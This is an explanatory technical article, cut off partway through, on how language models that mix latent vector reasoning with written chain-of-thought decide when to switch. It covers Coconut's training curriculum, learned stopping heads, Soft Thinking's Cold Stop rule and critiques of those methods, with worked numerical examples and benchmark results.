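# How language models decide when to switch between latent and text reasoning

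## What latent and text reasoning are, and what a switch has to decide

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Models that solve hard problems usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In text reasoning, each step is a token that the model samples from its vocabulary and that a person can read. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a continuous vector back into itself instead of a single chosen token, without producing a word. Some models do both within one answer, so they need a way to decide at each step whether to enter, stay in or leave latent reasoning (the switch decision).

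### One generation step

Every token has an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the embedding of token x as e(x). Given the tokens so far, the model looks up their embeddings, passes them through its layers and arrives at a vector for the latest position, the hidden state h. A matrix W, the language-model head, turns h into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

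p = softmax(W·h)

This is the next-token distribution. The model samples one token from it, appends that token's embedding to the input and repeats the procedure.

A transformer caches its internal activations, and later positions can read them, so a reasoning state can influence later steps without passing through a token. *Tyler* (2026), which describes a system for inserting latent steps into ordinary generation, slightly overstates the limit when it says that each state must pass through a token first. But the top layer's output does reach the bottom layer at the next position only as the chosen token, without the rest of the probability distribution.

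As an example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model assigns them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in case A and (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) in case B. The tokens' embeddings, in the same order, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

### Two kinds of latent input

A soft embedding averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σ p[v]·e(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

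*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) feeds this average back as the next input, after dropping the least likely tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Distribution A gives 0.5·(1, 0) + 0.3·(0, 1) + 0.2·(−1, 0) = (0.3, 0.3), which is not close to any of the three token embeddings. Distribution B gives (0.93, 0.03), which is nearly the embedding of the first token, so when the model is confident, a soft embedding hardly differs from that of the most likely text token.

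In hidden-state recurrence, the model uses h, the vector it would otherwise have turned into probabilities, directly as the next input, without choosing a token. Hao and colleagues built their system, Coconut, this way. If latent reasoning begins after position i, the input sequence is e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, … until the model returns to text. The latent steps don't require the distribution softmax(W·h), but anyone with access to the model can still compute it, so a switching rule can use the model's uncertainty in latent mode too.

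A soft embedding always lies among the embeddings the model already knows, so it can work without retraining, but a hidden state may lie outside them. Zhang and colleagues point out that models below about 7 billion parameters typically share one matrix between the input embeddings and the output head, which helps align hidden states with embeddings. Larger models use separate matrices, and their hidden states and embeddings lie in different spaces. Zhang and colleagues argue that even extensive retraining struggles to bridge this gap. Soft embeddings can also cause problems, because the model wasn't trained on such mixtures and long runs of them can collapse into repetition. Soft Thinking therefore ends the latent phase after several confident steps.

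### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure of confidence is the maximum probability, the probability of the likeliest token. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p[v]·log p[v]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum for A is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, which three equally likely tokens would give. The sum for B is 0.049 + 0.105 + 0.078, or about 0.23 nats.

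| Distribution | Probabilities | Maximum probability | Entropy (nats) | Soft embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.03 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| B | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.23 | (0.93, 0.03) |

Maximum probability and entropy usually agree, but they can disagree in a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A distribution with 0.5 on one token and the other half spread evenly over 500 tokens has the same maximum probability as A and an entropy of about 3.8 nats. A threshold on one measure therefore can't replace a threshold on the other.

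*Lapras* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning about time series, gives the usual reading that low entropy means the state puts nearly all its probability on one token, while high entropy means several continuations remain open. But uncertainty about the next token need not mean uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model that splits its probability between "so" and "thus" has high entropy even if it is certain of the mathematics. Training can also affect entropy. *A*-Thought-V2* (2026) reports higher entropy at latent positions than at text positions, and attributes most of the difference to the training targets. Its text positions are trained to predict one correct token, while its latent positions are trained to match a broad mixture of tokens from the step they compress. In such a model, an entropy threshold tuned on text would misjudge the latent steps.

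### Why mix the two

When the model samples from A, it picks the first token half the time and one of the others the rest of the time. It then continues from that token alone, so a poor choice starts it down a wrong branch, but the text leaves a record that people can follow. In *SwiReasoning*, Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025) argue for alternating between the two modes because text is readable but discards what the model knew about the alternatives, while latent reasoning keeps more of that information but can drift into noise. Hao and colleagues also argue that most words in a reasoning chain are there for fluency and a few require real planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each.

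The usual argument for latent steps is that they can carry more information than tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token, which carries about 15 bits, with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, which is about 2,700 times as much. That figure is the most the hidden state could hold. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of a latent step, d_eff·log₂B bits, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. Latent input has the advantage only when this capacity exceeds log₂ of the vocabulary size, and the formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur.

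The evidence suggests that models use little of the extra capacity soft embeddings offer. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B, an open model, on competition mathematics. They compared the model's predictions after the full mixture of tokens with its predictions after only the most likely token, and after only the second most likely. The mixture and the most likely token gave almost identical predictions, whereas the second token alone often gave completely different ones. When they mixed two tokens by hand with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the first then displaced the second. The benchmark scores are consistent with this. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, plain soft embeddings averaged 72.1% over eight benchmarks, close to the 71.6% for text that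 always takes the most likely token and below the 78.5% for sampled text. These models had no training on soft inputs, so the result does not carry over to systems trained to reason with vectors.

In theory, each medium has a distinct advantage. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a problem as a graph of small computations that depend on one another. Text reasoning can work through the graph node by node, so the number of steps grows with the graph's size, while latent reasoning can handle a whole layer at once, so the number grows with the graph's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten layers. However, the latent construction needs a model whose parameter count grows with the graph. Text reasoning also involves random sampling, and Xu and Sato prove that this allows reliable approximate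 counting in cases where deterministic latent reasoning cannot feasibly count exactly. These results show what some suitably built model could compute, but they do not establish that training finds such a model.

There is some evidence that vectors can do part of the reasoning a model would otherwise write out. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a base model that also carried its latent state forward often wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems when its prompt had no worked examples. The effect weakened after instruction tuning. The suggested explanation is that the tuning examples came from ordinary written reasoning and taught the model to write out every step again.

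### Entry, length of stay and exit

A switch decision has up to three parts: entry (moving from text to latent reasoning at a particular step), length of stay (the number of latent steps that follow) and exit (returning to text). A single decision can settle both length and exit. A system that inserts a block of eight vectors on entry needs no separate exit decision, and one that checks a condition after every latent step doesn't need to choose a length, because it continues until the condition holds. *Tyler* uses a similar division into when to think, what to compute and how much to allocate. "What to compute" refers to the kind of latent computation, which matters only for systems that offer several kinds.

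Each part of the decision can be made by the designer, an external rule, or the trained model. The designer can set a schedule in advance, such as starting latent reasoning right after the question and always running it for six steps. An external rule can compare a measure of the model's distribution with a threshold during generation, without changing the weights. The trained model can decide through an added component, such as a gate or router, or by producing a special token that marks the start or end of a latent span. A system can use different methods for different parts of the decision. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues fixed where latent reasoning starts and tried two ways of ending it, a trained classifier and a constant length. The two worked about equally well, and they kept the constant length because it was simpler.

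Which side of the threshold triggers latent reasoning matters as much as the threshold itself. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, A is above it and B is below. One designer might send A to latent reasoning, arguing that an uncertain model should avoid committing to one token. Another might send A to text, arguing that averaging three conflicting tokens gives a muddled input, and use latent steps for cases like B, where the average is close to a real token. The entropy values are the same under both rules, so they can't settle which rule is better.

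### Training a model to decide

Designers who want the model itself to decide when to switch often use reinforcement learning, particularly group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. For each question the model samples a group of answers, and a reward function or reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets +1.73 and the rest −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training then multiplies the advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and adjusts the weights to make tokens from good answers more likely. A clip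 on the ratio and a penalty for straying from a reference model keep the changes small. GRPO therefore requires the probability of each sampled step. For a text step this is available. The first token of A had probability 0.5, and if an update raises it to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. In a plain latent step, the soft embedding given A is (0.3, 0.3) every time. The model draws nothing at random, so the step has no sampling probability from which to form a ratio.

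*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) separates two difficulties, the lack of exploration and the lack of a per-step probability. Adding noise addresses both. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then applies a softmax to get new weights for the soft embedding. At a temperature of one, noise of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 would turn A's weights into roughly (0.33, 0.59, 0.09), giving the second token the largest weight. Because the noise has a known density, GRPO can form its ratio from that density instead of from a token's probability. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO on ordinary text by an average of 0.13 percentage points with one attempt per question and 2.19 points with 32 attempts. The gain with one attempt is too small to justify leaving text, but the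 gain with 32 suggests that the noisy latent paths vary more usefully between attempts.

Noise can also disturb a model that learned without it. In the chess experiments of *The Weight of Silence* (2026), GRPO's gradient reached only the words after the latent steps while those steps were deterministic. Replacing them with sampled tokens let the gradient reach them too, but the share of legal moves started at 44%, below the 48% of the earlier training stage, which had prepared the model for hidden states.

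GRPO can train the choice between text and latent reasoning if the model samples that choice, either from a router's probabilities or by drawing a special token. A sampled choice has a probability, which GRPO can raise or lower even if every latent vector that follows is deterministic.

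## Coconut: switching points fixed by a training curriculum

Coconut is the simplest of the systems that switch between latent and text reasoning, because its switching points are the same for every question. The model starts latent reasoning right after the question, continues for a set number of steps and then switches to text. Hao and colleagues trained it with a curriculum, a training schedule that replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones stage by stage. They took the idea from an earlier method, iCoT, which gradually removes the written steps without replacing them. SWITCH, a later system that lets the model choose when to enter latent reasoning, also uses a training curriculum.

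### The curriculum, stage by stage

The model trains on questions with written step-by-step solutions. Stage 0 uses the full solutions. In stage k, k·c latent steps replace the first k written steps, where c is the number of latent steps per written step. A boundary token marks each end of the latent span, and these tokens don't count as latent steps. If a solution has fewer than k written steps, stage k removes all of them.

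GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems like this one: a shop buys 4 boxes of 6 pens, gives away 5 pens and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does it take in? For this benchmark, Hao and colleagues used c = 2 and three stages after stage 0, followed by one extra stage.

| Stage | Latent steps | Text the model must still produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4×6=24; 24−5=19; 19×2=38; answer 38 |
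| 1 | 2 | 24−5=19; 19×2=38; answer 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 19×2=38; answer 38 |
| 3 | 6 | answer 38 |
| Extra | 6 | answer 38 |

In stage 1, the model reads the question and the opening token. Its hidden state at the opening token becomes the first latent input, and its hidden state at the first latent position becomes the second. After the closing token, the model has to predict "24−5=19" and the rest of the text. The loss penalizes low probability on the correct tokens in this remaining text and excludes the question and the latent positions.

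Training doesn't directly require the two vectors to represent "4×6=24". Their only training signal is the gradient from the later text, so they change in whatever way makes that text easier to predict. The model can still attend to the question while it generates that text, so it could compute the 24 then instead of in the vectors. By stage 3, the answer is the only text left to learn from.

The extra stage makes no difference to this problem, but a four-step solution still has its last step written out at stage 3. The extra stage removes that step and keeps the number of latent steps at six, so by the end of training the model uses six latent steps for every problem, however many written steps the solution had.

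Training is slow because each latent step needs the hidden state from the one before, so a stage with n latent steps takes n + 1 sequential passes through the model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose with each increase in c from 0 to 2. At c = 3, the loss spiked when three latent steps were added at once, and accuracy fell slightly and varied more.

### Leaving latent mode

When the trained model answers a question, the software inserts both boundary tokens, with as many latent steps between them as in the last training stage. Hao and colleagues chose this constant length over a classifier trained to decide when to stop latent reasoning, which had worked about equally well. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that Hao and colleagues gave no further details of the classifier. Without its accuracy or average number of steps, the comparison is weak evidence on whether a learned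 exit is worth having.

Hao and colleagues also varied the switching point by hand on ProsQA, a dataset they built from chains of invented categories. A question might state, among many irrelevant facts, that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, and then ask whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Using one set of weights, they placed the closing token after zero to six latent steps, and the model wrote out the remaining steps. With more latent steps, accuracy rose, and the written chains contained fewer links that were absent from the question and fewer paths to the wrong category.

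### Results on GPT-2 and larger models

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The third benchmark, ProntoQA, also has logic questions about invented categories, but with fewer distracting branches than ProsQA. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets for text reasoning and Coconut.

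| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum without latent steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens as the latent steps | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

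On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as the model that answered directly, but 8.8 points less accurate than text reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for text reasoning. On ProsQA, it was 19.5 points more accurate than text reasoning.

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a search that keeps several paths open. In one example, they made the model write text after its first latent step, and the most likely next category had a probability of only 0.33. After the second latent step, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87, so the first step had not settled which branch the model would follow. But the last two rows of the table give reason to doubt that the vectors explain the accuracy. The same curriculum reached 95.5% on ProsQA with no latent steps, and 96.6% with pause tokens, which are identical placeholders that carry no state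 forward as input. Most of the gain over text on ProsQA therefore seems to come from removing the written steps gradually. On GSM8K, the vectors did help, by 10 points over the pause tokens. The section on monitoring covers later experiments that test the effects of Coconut's latent steps by intervening on them.

The gains were smaller in larger models. On GSM8K, Coconut with c = 1 raised accuracy over answering directly from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that models with more pretraining on language find it harder to move to latent reasoning.

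### Exploration, exact computation and the need for a curriculum

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer a theory for why Coconut did well on ProsQA and badly on GSM8K. The theory is based on the probability of the most likely token at each step, which they call the Symbolic Index, I. The top two scores before the softmax differ by at least log(I/(1−I)). For distribution B from the previous section, where I = 0.95, the difference is at least 2.9. For distribution A, where I = 0.5, the bound is zero, and the actual difference is about 0.5.

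A wide gap protects text reasoning that always picks the likeliest token. Noise too small to close the gap leaves the choice unchanged, and the next step receives exactly the same embedding as it would have without the noise. Coconut has no such reset, because it passes the noisy vector on. Zou and colleagues give the expected squared error after M latent steps as

d·σ²·(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

where d is the size of the vector, σ² is the variance of the noise added to each number in it and L is the most that one step can magnify an error. With L = 1.1, the error after six steps is about 10 times that of a single step, and with L = 0.9 it is about 4 times. Since L is a maximum, the formula really gives an upper limit on the error, although Zou and colleagues state it as an equality.

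The same certainty works against exploration. The higher the maximum probability, the further the distribution must be from an even spread over the valid next steps. For a choice among B options, Zou and colleagues put the distance at no less than

log B + I·log I + (1 − I)·log((1 − I)/(B − 1))

With three options, this comes to 0.06 for distribution A and 0.87 for distribution B. The formula is correct for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution to the even one, which equals log B minus the entropy, where B is the number of options. Zou and colleagues state it for the divergence in the opposite direction, where it can fail, for example with ten options and I = 0.5. The qualitative point still holds, because a model that is nearly certain of one option cannot also spread its probability evenly.

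The theory was tested on GPT-2 by adding random noise. Text reasoning kept its accuracy until the noise passed a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy declined even with the smallest amounts of noise. Coconut's decline was faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA, as the theory predicts. But the noise was added to Coconut's hidden states and to the text model's states just before the output, so the two tests were not quite equivalent. The Symbolic Index is also a doubtful measure here. It was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, but Coconut's loss excludes the latent positions, so the model was not trained to give meaningful probabilities there.

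Results from another training method, CODI, suggest that the weakness at arithmetic is not inherent in passing vectors forward. Like Coconut, CODI feeds hidden states back into the model without turning them into tokens, but it trains one model to solve each problem both in text and in latent steps. Training pulls the hidden state just before the latent path's answer towards the matching state on the text path. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, report that GPT-2 scores 42.3% on GSM8K with CODI, 34.1% with Coconut and 44.1% with text reasoning, so CODI closes most of the gap between Coconut and text.

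CODI also bears on the claim that a curriculum is theoretically necessary. Zou and colleagues argue that a model without one learns from its own latent states, which encode shortcuts from question to answer, and that more data can't fix this. With a curriculum, they argue, the model in effect learns from good latent states, and its shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Both proofs assume the point that most needs support. The first assumes that the self-generated states are worse than ideal ones, and the second that the curriculum supplies samples of the ideal ones. Coconut's collapse without its curriculum fits the argument, but CODI's success without stages suggests that the model needs guidance from written solutions, which a curriculum is one way to provide.

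### Learning when to stop

Coconut uses a fixed number of latent steps regardless of a problem's difficulty. The pen problem needs three operations, and Coconut would use the same six latent steps on a problem that needs one or five. This wastes computation on easy problems and may leave too few steps for hard ones.

If the right length is known for each training example, a stopping rule is easy to train. In *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026), each training example comes with a trace of T steps. A small classifier, or stopping head, reads each latent state and learns to output "continue" for the first T states and "stop" at the next one. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) uses only the question to set the length before latent reasoning begins. DeepSeek models rate each training question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and training uses the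 ratings to compare questions with one another, so nobody has to specify the correct number of steps. For most problems the right number is unknown, and three other methods try to learn it from whether the answers are correct.

**Learning When to Stop.** Ning and colleagues added a binary stopping head to Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained the model with CODI's method on GSM8K-Aug, a version of GSM8K that GPT-4 had expanded to about 385,000 problems, and then used GRPO to adjust the length of its reasoning. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, with a small adjustment for its length relative to the other correct answers in the group. If every answer in the group is correct, the question counts as easy and shorter reasoning gets a higher reward. Otherwise, longer reasoning does. For example, if three of four answers are correct and used 2, 4 and 6 latent steps, their rewards are 0.95, 1.00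 and 1.05. The adjustment's coefficient is 0.1 for harder questions but only 0.0001 for easy ones. The smaller coefficient can still affect training because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and when every answer is correct, the rewards differ only by length.

Before GRPO, the model used six latent steps on every problem. Afterward it averaged 1.76, about 71% fewer. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, rising from 49.73% to 50.11%, or about five more correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. A second version started with a variable length of 6 to 11 steps. GRPO cut its average from 8.28 steps to 1.91, but accuracy fell from 51.40% to 48.14%. Ordinary text reasoning scored 57.09%, using an average of 28.5 tokens.

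Wrong answers were more common among the longer runs, which suggests that the model spent more steps on harder problems. However, neither version exceeded the maximum length it had used before GRPO. The reward for longer reasoning was meant to improve accuracy on hard problems, but there is no sign that it did. The experiment does show that this model needed far fewer than six steps for most problems in this dataset.

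**SLPO.** You and colleagues trained their stopping head on the correctness of the answer at each possible length. Their method, surrogate latent policy optimization (SLPO), starts from finished Coconut and CODI models. For each problem it runs the model for 12 latent steps, four times over, with random dropout to vary the path. It then makes the model answer after 3 steps, after 4 and so on up to 12, and records which lengths give a correct answer. The head outputs a stopping probability ρ at each step, so the probability of stopping at step t is

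P(t) = ρₜ × the product of (1 − ρₖ) over all earlier steps k

The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the head assigns to lengths that give correct answers. Suppose the head never stops before step 3, and its stopping probability is 0.2 at step 3 and 0.5 at steps 4 and 5. The overall probabilities of stopping at these three steps are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If only lengths 4 and 5 give the right answer, the total is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51.

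Reinforcement learning then adjusts the head and the latent reasoning together, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because latent steps have no sampling probability, SLPO repeats each step with several dropout patterns, fits a Gaussian to the results and uses its density in place of a probability. The table shows averages over GSM8K, GSM-Hard (which has larger numbers) and MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic problems).

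| Model | Accuracy with six steps | Accuracy with SLPO | Average steps with SLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 40.87% | 42.13% | 6.03 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 47.59% | 47.66% | 11.74 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.29% | 25.01% | 7.63 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 54.59% | 54.95% | 5.79 |

SLPO reduced the number of steps in only one of the four models, by 3.5%. The CODI model on GPT-2 nearly always ran to the limit of 12 steps, which almost doubled its computation for a gain of 0.07 points. This is not surprising, because neither the stopping head's loss nor the reward favours shorter reasoning. The accuracy gains can't be credited to the stopping head, since reinforcement learning also changed the latent reasoning. You et al. describe the lengths as adapting to difficulty, but the correlation between a problem's failure rate and its length was 0.30 on validation problems and 0.26 on test problems,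 so difficulty accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in length. The benefit was clearer with repeated attempts, where the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 8 or 16 tries rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, found that extra latent steps can do harm as well as waste time. They tracked which answer a Coconut-type model favoured after each step on ProsQA. Once the model favoured the correct answer, later steps overturned it about as often (15.6%) as they restored it (16.1%).

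The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a separate estimator. Gₜ is the share of sampled answers that are correct if the model stops at depth t. The remaining progress is the best G over all depths minus the best G reached so far. Suppose G over six steps is 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The remaining progress is 0.2 after step 3 and zero after step 4. A fixed six-step schedule would continue anyway, and accuracy would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Future values of G aren't available while the model is running, so the estimator predicts the remaining progress from the current and two preceding latent steps, using the model's confidence, the stability of its predictions and a compressed copy of the hidden state.

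The method makes this prediction once per problem and ranks it against earlier predictions to get a number u between 0 and 1. It then allows a fraction ρ₀ + 0.5·(2u − 1) of the remaining steps, limited to between 0 and 1, where ρ₀ is a baseline set in advance. With three steps left, ρ₀ = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the fraction is 0.8, which gives 2.4 steps. The method rounds this randomly, to 2 steps with probability 0.6 or 3 with probability 0.4, so the same problem can get a different number of steps each time it is run.

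Chen and colleagues tested six latent reasoners based on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, on GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. The adaptive method cut latent steps by 11% to 29%, and accuracy rose by 0 to 7.2 points. The largest gain was for Coconut on MultiArith, from 71.7% to 78.9%. On GSM8K no gain exceeded 2.3 points. The adaptive method usually scored higher than a shorter fixed length. With a budget of four steps, CODI on GPT-2 scored 41.5% on GSM8K with the adaptive method and 36.6% with a fixed length. The fixed length was slightly better in some cases, mostly among the Coconut models.

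They also compared their estimator with other stopping signals at the same average computation. It beat adapted versions of Ning and colleagues' rule and *Dynamic K-Head* in every setting, by up to 4.9 points. But these were approximations applied to frozen models, whereas Ning and colleagues trained the model and its stopping head together. The model's confidence in its current answer beat the estimator by 2.3 points on MultiArith and marginally on SVAMP. Unlike confidence, the estimator also needs a separate fit for each combination of model and task.

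### What a log shows and what an operator can set

In a log of Coconut's output, an operator can see the opening token, six vectors that don't read as words, the closing token and the text that follows. The operator can't learn anything about the problem from the position of the switch, because it never changes. If the log stores the vectors, the operator can convert them into token probabilities, though the probabilities may mean little.

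The operator can choose how many latent steps to run without retraining, as the ProsQA experiment showed. Setting the number to zero makes the model write out its whole chain. How much a change affects accuracy depends on the model and the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, cutting the fixed length from six steps to four lowered Coconut's MultiArith accuracy on GPT-2 from 71.7% to 41.7%, but left CODI's on Llama at 97.2%. Changing the ratio c or the number of training stages requires retraining.

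With a stopping head, an operator can also log the stopping probability after every latent step and the length the model used. An unusually long run might be worth checking, but SLPO's weak correlations make length a poor guide to difficulty, and length doesn't show what the model was computing. The operator can set the maximum length and the threshold at which the head stops latent reasoning. A higher threshold makes the model continue for longer. You and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Chen and colleagues' method uses the baseline ρ₀ instead of a threshold, and reproducing a run also requires recording the random rounding. In all three methods, latent reasoning still begins right after the question, so the head controls only when it ends.

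## Soft Thinking and LaTER: one exit from latent reasoning, triggered by the model's own signals

Soft Thinking and LaTER also begin in latent mode and leave it once, but in their basic forms neither needs training. Both use the model's next-token distribution to decide when to end latent reasoning. They check whether a stop marker has become the most likely next token, and they measure the distribution's entropy. Soft Thinking treats a long run of low entropy as a reason to stop, while LaTER treats high entropy as one.

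### Cold Stop

In Soft Thinking, every reasoning step feeds back a soft embedding, and only the final answer is text. Reasoning models normally close their written reasoning with a special end-of-thinking token. Soft Thinking keeps this exit: when that token becomes the likeliest one, the model starts writing its answer. Zhang and colleagues added a second exit, Cold Stop, because long runs of soft embeddings can trap the model in repetition. The rule has two settings, an entropy threshold τ and a run length k:

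1. After each latent step, compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is below τ, add one to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. When the counter reaches k, insert the end-of-thinking token and begin the answer.

Here is an invented sequence with τ = 0.1 nats and k = 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
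| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At step 3, the model is one step from stopping, but the higher entropy at step 4 resets the counter. It leaves latent mode at step 7.

The code that Zhang and colleagues released uses much stricter settings, τ = 0.01 and k = 256. Entropy falls below 0.01 nats only when the most likely token has a probability of about 99.9% or more, and it has to stay that low for 256 steps in a row. Ordinary reasoning contains many small choices of wording that would reset the counter. At these settings, Cold Stop probably mainly detects loops, and would not stop a model that has found the answer but keeps checking it in varied words.

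### Soft Thinking's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Soft Thinking with three open models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Compared with sampled text, it raised average accuracy from 83.8% to 86.3% for QwQ-32B, and by 1.7 and 1.1 points for two DeepSeek models. Correct solutions were 12% to 22% shorter. On three programming benchmarks, the accuracy gains were under one point.

These 2025 results are now mostly of historical interest. The comparison favoured Soft Thinking because Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of τ and k and reported the best ones. Their code's instructions also recommend adjusting the settings for each benchmark. The largest gain for QwQ-32B was 6.5 points on AIME 2024, or about two of the competition exam's 30 problems.

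Wu and colleagues reran Soft Thinking with the same code on three 32-billion-parameter models, and it averaged below sampled text on all of them. Over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking averaged 80.1% on QwQ-32B, compared with 82.4% for sampled text, and 79.2% on Skywork-OR1-32B, compared with 83.0%. The conference version of their paper corrects Soft Thinking's average on the DeepSeek model from the 72.1% given earlier to 71.5%, which is slightly below the average for text generated by always choosing the most likely token.

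Cold Stop may explain part of the disagreement. In Wu and colleagues' description of Soft Thinking, the model leaves latent mode only when the end-of-thinking token is the likeliest. Their scores for QwQ-32B are close to those that Zhang and colleagues got when they turned Cold Stop off:

| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text, Zhang and colleagues | 76.9% | 62.0% |
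| Soft Thinking with Cold Stop, Zhang and colleagues | 83.3% | 62.7% |
| Soft Thinking without Cold Stop, Zhang and colleagues | 73.3% | 57.0% |
| Soft Thinking, Wu and colleagues | 76.7% | 57.7% |

In the original results on these two benchmarks, the whole advantage over text depended on the exit rule. Without Cold Stop, some runs repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Cold Stop made such runs end with an answer, and the average length over all AIME problems fell from 12,991 steps to 11,445. The average for correctly solved problems rose from 9,457 to 10,627, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model now solving harder problems that need longer reasoning.

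### The single-thread objection

Zhang and colleagues argue that soft embeddings let a model explore several reasoning paths at once. In exact terms, the probability of an answer is a sum over every possible first reasoning token, with each token's contribution weighted by its probability:

p(answer) = Σ p(t)·p(answer | t)

Soft Thinking approximates this sum by feeding in the weighted average of the tokens once, and it repeats the approximation at every later step. This works only if the model's output for the averaged input is roughly the weighted average of its outputs from running each token separately.

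Wu and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. After "Okay," the model gave "so" a probability of 0.56 and "let" 0.44. If "me" followed "let" nine times in ten, averaging separate runs would give "me" a probability of about 0.4 at the next step. After the soft embedding, the probability of "me" was actually below one in a million, while "I", which fits after "so", had 0.90. The model had in effect continued from "so" alone. The tests described earlier, on nearly a million steps, showed the same pattern.

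Soft Thinking repeatedly favors the most likely token, so it resembles greedy decoding, which always picks that token. Wu and colleagues wrote out the most likely token at each latent step and found that the result overlapped with greedy text much more than sampled text did. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) also casts doubt on the content of the mixtures. It examined the top three tokens at selected steps in five problems and found that they often had no meaningful relation to the problem, though five problems are too few to show how common this is.

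To fix this, Wu and colleagues added random Gumbel noise to the weights of each soft embedding, so that the most likely token no longer always dominates. Average accuracy was then 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than with sampled text across the three models. Dirichlet noise beat text for only one of the three. Soft inputs can be useful, but the benefit seems to depend on randomness, and the evidence for parallel search is weak. Zhang and colleagues have since added both kinds of noise to their code. They also warn that Soft Thinking works less well in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and sometimes up to 14 billion.

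### LaTER: latent exploration, then written verification

*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for latent-then-explicit reasoning, has the model explore a problem in a short latent phase, then work through it in ordinary text and give its answer. The model keeps the cache from the latent phase, so the written reasoning can draw on it.

LaTER uses hidden-state recurrence, but it doesn't feed the hidden state back directly. When Zhang and colleagues tried that on QwQ-32B without training, the model solved no problems and always ran to the length limit. LaTER first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix:

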